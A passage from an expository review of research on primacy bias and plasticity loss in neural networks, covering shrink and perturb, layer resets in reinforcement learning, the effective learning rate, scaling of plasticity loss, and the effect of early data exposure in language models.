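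Ash and Adams trace the problem to unbalanced gradients. A network that already fits the first half of the data gets very little gradient from it, so the new examples dominate the updates. Their repair, called shrink and perturb, changes every weight once before the second stage:

θ_new = λθ + noise, with λ between 0 and 1

In a simple network with L layers and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by λ multiplies the final class scores by λᴸ. This keeps the ranking of the classes but makes the network less confident. For example, suppose a three-layer network choosing between two classes scores the correct one 5 points higher on an old example, giving it 99.3% confidence. With λ = 0.6, the difference falls to 1.08 and the confidence to about 75%, so the example produces a substantial gradient again. When Ash and Adams added images 1,000 at a time, using this λ with a little noise matched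 the accuracy of retraining from scratch in much less time.

The best way to repair a network after a warm start may depend on its size. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) reports that weight penalties worked well in most small networks but gave no advantage in VGG-16, a larger image classifier. Shrink and perturb worked well in VGG-16 but helped the small networks only slightly.

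The amount of later data matters too. When Ash and Adams pretrained a network on one set of images and then trained it on another, pretraining often helped if the second set was small. Once the second set was large enough, a network trained from scratch frequently did better.

### Agents that cannot learn from good experience

A bad start can stop an agent trained by reward from learning even from useful experience that it has already collected.

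In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) showed that overtraining on early experience can impair later learning. Their agent, a simulated four-legged robot learning to run, stored its experience in a buffer and trained on it repeatedly. In an extreme test, they updated the agent 100,000 times on its first 100 observations before normal training began. It had still not recovered after almost a million new steps.

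In a milder test, the agent made nine updates for every step it took and performed poorly. A copy with new random weights, given the first agent's stored experience, quickly approached the best possible performance. The experience was good enough, so the problem was in the first agent's network.

To fix this, they periodically reset some or all of the network's layers while keeping the buffer. The table shows scores averaged over the middle half of the results, which limits the influence of outliers.

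| Task and algorithm | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games, SPR | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| Simulated robots, SAC | 501 | 656 |
| Simulated robots from camera images, DrQ | 569 | 762 |

After each reset, performance dropped but soon recovered because the agent could relearn from the buffer. Emptying the buffer as well seriously harmed performance. Resets brought no major benefit on tasks the agent already learned reliably.

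Nikishin and colleagues describe the problem as overfitting to early experience. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers have since moved towards causes they can measure inside the network, including units that stop responding, weights that grow too large and features that become redundant.

### Raising the effective learning rate

Growing weights can make a network harder to change even if the learning rate stays constant. Many networks normalise their internal values, so doubling all the weights in a layer leaves the output almost unchanged. The effect of each step then depends on its size relative to the weights. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, use an effective learning rate, which is η/‖θ‖² for gradient descent and η/‖θ‖ for optimisers such as Adam, where η is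 the learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. If ‖θ‖ doubles while η stays constant, the effective rate falls to a quarter of its original value under gradient descent, or half under Adam.

This complicates experiments, such as those on blurred images and forgotten languages, that used a constant learning rate to show that a falling rate did not cause a trace, because the effective rate may have fallen anyway.

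It also suggests another reason shrink and perturb works. In a normalised network, scaling the weights by 0.6 multiplies the effective learning rate by about 2.8 under gradient descent and 1.7 under Adam, which should make early features easier to overwrite.

Lyle and colleagues tested this by keeping the weights at their original length and raising the learning rate again when new data arrived. They trained image classifiers on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on the full set for another 70. Final accuracy was the same whatever the size of the first set. Raising the rate without fixing the length of the weights worked less well, although Pawlak had closed a similar gap by resetting the learning rate alone.

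A network can still be repaired after long training. In another experiment, a small transformer memorised a fifth of the possible additions modulo 117 but could not solve the others. Even after several hundred thousand steps, raising the learning rate to 0.01 made it learn the general rule, while 0.001 was too low.

The large steps produced by a high learning rate can erase a bad start, but they can also destroy useful learning. In reinforcement learning, repeatedly raising the rate improved scores in several Atari games but made training unstable in others. Gains were more consistent when the rate was repeatedly raised only early in training and then held low.

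Reinforcement learning seems to change language models much less than training on demonstrations does. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, predicted the outputs of published models from a linear approximation around their starting weights. The KL divergence between the predicted and actual outputs was 0.04 to 0.13 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but 12.7 and 17.9 for two trained on demonstrations. The models differ in their training data, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. Still, traces from pretraining are more likely to survive a stage that changes the model so little.

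Nguyen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems. Pass@128 on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, rose from 68.8% to 69.9% after training on hard problems but fell to 66.4% after training on easy ones. They attribute the slow progress on hard problems to reliance on features from pretraining. The language-model results don't establish that cause, because only the experiments with small image classifiers include a randomly initialised control.

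### Larger models lose plasticity later

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured how prolonged training affects a model's ability to learn something new. They trained models with 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time, and repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell.

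Knowledge of other languages helped most of the models at first, but every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The decline began after the first cycle in the smallest model and after the seventh in a model with 83 million parameters. The researchers fitted the formula

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ P^0.8269

where P is the number of parameters outside the word embeddings and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. Doubling P therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens, though this extrapolates to three times the size of the largest model tested.

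Neither the optimiser nor the learning rate explains the decline, because the optimiser restarted and the learning rate returned to the same level with each new language. The decline also occurred without abrupt changes of language, in models with up to 27 million parameters trained on a constant mixture. But the effect was small enough that differences between languages often obscured it.

This experiment measures the downside of long training in general, not the trace of a particular early phase. But it does show that further training can make a model harder to change, as well as giving it more time to recover.

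### Wide networks and random labels

Harwani and Zheng tested directly whether size protects a model from its early data. They define primacy sensitivity for a model with N parameters as

Δ(N) = limit, as t → ∞, of [loss after other data first − loss after target data first]

where t is the number of training steps and both runs have the same second phase. A positive value means that the model that began on other data ends up worse on the target. In practice, they train until performance on the target levels off.

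In the first experiments, small networks learned to classify handwritten digits, Japanese characters or items of clothing. The first training phase had 30,000 updates, either on correctly labelled images or on images with random labels. The second had 120,000 updates, three quarters of them on correct labels and the rest on a new set of random labels. Narrow networks that started with random labels ended up much less accurate than those that started with correct ones. This gap shrank sharply with width and was almost zero in the widest networks.

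The damage persisted even after the narrow networks could no longer reproduce most of the random labels that had caused it. Harwani and Zheng suggest that wide networks can learn the real task with units that the early phase hardly used. As width increased, the units most active after the first phase overlapped less with those most active after the second. But under the strictest definition of "most active", the overlap rose again in larger networks, so the evidence for this explanation is mixed.

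### Language models that start elsewhere

Harwani and Zheng then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. In the first half of training, the models trained on either English or one other kind of text (code, mathematics, German or Finnish). In the second half, three quarters of the updates used English and the rest used the other text. At all three sizes, the models that started on the other text had a higher final loss on English than those that started on English.

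A proposed remedy, Exposure Therapy, trains the model on some of the later data from the start. It replaces 30% of updates throughout training with updates on text from a fixed tenth of the English data. This lowered the loss on English at every model size tested, and the average loss over English and the other text.

The models differed in how much English they saw as well as when they saw it:

| Training | Share of updates in English |
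|---|---|
| English first | 87.5% |
| Other text first | 37.5% |
| Other text first, with Exposure Therapy | about 56% |

The English-first models had more than twice as many English updates as those that started on other text, so they would probably have had a lower English loss even if the order of the text had no effect. Exposure Therapy also increases the total amount of English, so its lower average loss could come from splitting training more evenly between the two kinds of text, since both count equally in the test.

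A better control would be a model trained from random weights on the second phase alone, with the same English text as the models that started on other text. The early text would have harmed those models if they did worse than the control and helped them if they did better, even though the definition above could still count the helpful effect as primacy bias.

The other text also remained in training, making up a quarter of the second phase. Harwani and Zheng removed the early data completely in a reversed experiment, where 100-million-parameter models trained on English first and then only on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. Mixing some of the later data into the English phase made little difference to the final loss on code or mathematics, but it still helped with German and Finnish. This is their closest test of a fully temporary phase, and it gives little sign that early English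 harmed the learning of code.

The larger models also trained on more text, so comparing sizes doesn't show what happens when a model gains capacity but its data stays the same. Text per parameter fell from 2.9 bytes in the smallest model to 1.4 in the largest. Data probably limited these models more than capacity did, although the researchers describe them as short of capacity. At roughly four bytes per token, the largest had about a third of a token per parameter, compared with 20 in Shinnick and colleagues' experiments. After so little training, the gap could also be like the error in the shallow bowl, which shrinks slowly but eventually disappears.

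The billion-parameter result therefore does not contradict the finding that wide image networks recover. It also doesn't extend that finding to language models.

### A little of the later data early

Other work supports starting early on data meant for later training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that models had a lower loss on specialised text when a small share of it was mixed into pretraining before fine-tuning than when it was all saved for fine-tuning. They also forgot less of their general knowledge. The advantage remained when both groups of models trained on general text again during fine-tuning.

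*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers an explanation based on a simplified model. In this model, pretraining learns a feature only if the feature's strength is above a threshold. Suppose a specialised feature has strength β in the later data and zero in the general data. If the later data makes up a share α of pretraining, the feature's strength becomes αβ. With β = 2 and a threshold of 0.05, pretraining learns the feature only if the later data's share is above 2.5%.

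On this account, early exposure helps only with features that the model does not already learn from general text. That may be why it made little difference for code and mathematics in the reversed experiment but helped with German and Finnish, which have less in common with English.

### What remains of a forgotten language

Plantinga and colleagues found that early training on German helped speech-recognition models relearn German faster after a switch to French. They also measured how much of the early German remained in the models before relearning.

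They played 500 German recordings to each model, calculated how similarly it represented each pair, and compared these similarities between models. A score of 0% means the typical match between a French-only and a German-only model, and 100% means the match between two models trained on the same language. In the lowest four layers, models that had switched from German to French scored 8.3% against German-only models (95% confidence interval 2.9% to 13.7%). The score fell until about 15,000 updates in French and then stayed level.

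Much of this trace may not be specific to German. Models that had switched from English to French scored 6.3%, and the two groups' confidence intervals overlap widely. Relearning speed separates the groups better. Models with early German reached 70% accuracy in 12.8% fewer steps than models with early English (confidence interval 10.9% to 14.8%).

More early training did not always leave a larger trace. The average trace over four language switches, measured on a slightly different scale, rose from about 4% after 3,400 updates in the first language to about 8% after 5,000, but had begun to decline by 8,400.

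All the models had 109 million parameters, so the experiment says nothing about size.

### Why 1% can help and half can hurt

Brief early training on procedural data improved some language models, but Harwani and Zheng found a higher English loss after a long early phase on other text. The experiments differ in the length and content of the early phase and in how the researchers evaluated the result.

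| Experiment | Early data | Amount | Later language loss | Other result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Simple operations on lists | 0.1% to 0.3% of training tokens | Lower | Better results on later tasks |
| Shinnick and colleagues | Stack task | About 1% | Similar or slightly higher | Better answers to multi-step questions |
| Harwani and Zheng | Code, mathematics, German or Finnish | Half of training, then a quarter of the second half | Higher | Usually lower average loss over both kinds of text |

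The most obvious difference is the amount of training given to the early stage. Shinnick and colleagues added the stack stage to a full course of web text, so their models missed no ordinary training. In Harwani and Zheng's experiment, the other text replaced English. Even a useless early stage would set a model back only slightly if it took up 1% of training, but a great deal if it took up 50%.

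In the experiments on procedural data, using more of it did not reliably improve results. Jiang and colleagues found no clear relation between the number of procedural tokens and the gain on small collections of text and code. Shinnick and colleagues repeated the stack stage three times during training on web text. Scores were higher on two sets of questions but lower on MuSiQue than with a single stage at the start.

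Whether a small dose helps also depends on its content. The queue task took as much training as the stack task but made later answers worse. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the tokens within their procedural sequences, which kept the same symbols but destroyed the rules, the gains on algorithmic tasks disappeared.

The choice of test can reverse the conclusion. The slightly higher web-text loss of Shinnick and colleagues' larger models would count as a small primacy bias by Harwani and Zheng's measure, yet the stack stage improved those models' answers to some multi-step questions. The models that started on code or mathematics may also have gained abilities that a test of English loss would miss.

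The results probably conflict mainly because the experiments use different amounts of early data, but none of them varies the early share from 1% to 50% while keeping the later text the same. There is also little sign yet that the useful effect disappears in larger models, since Jiang and colleagues still found gains at 1.3 billion parameters.
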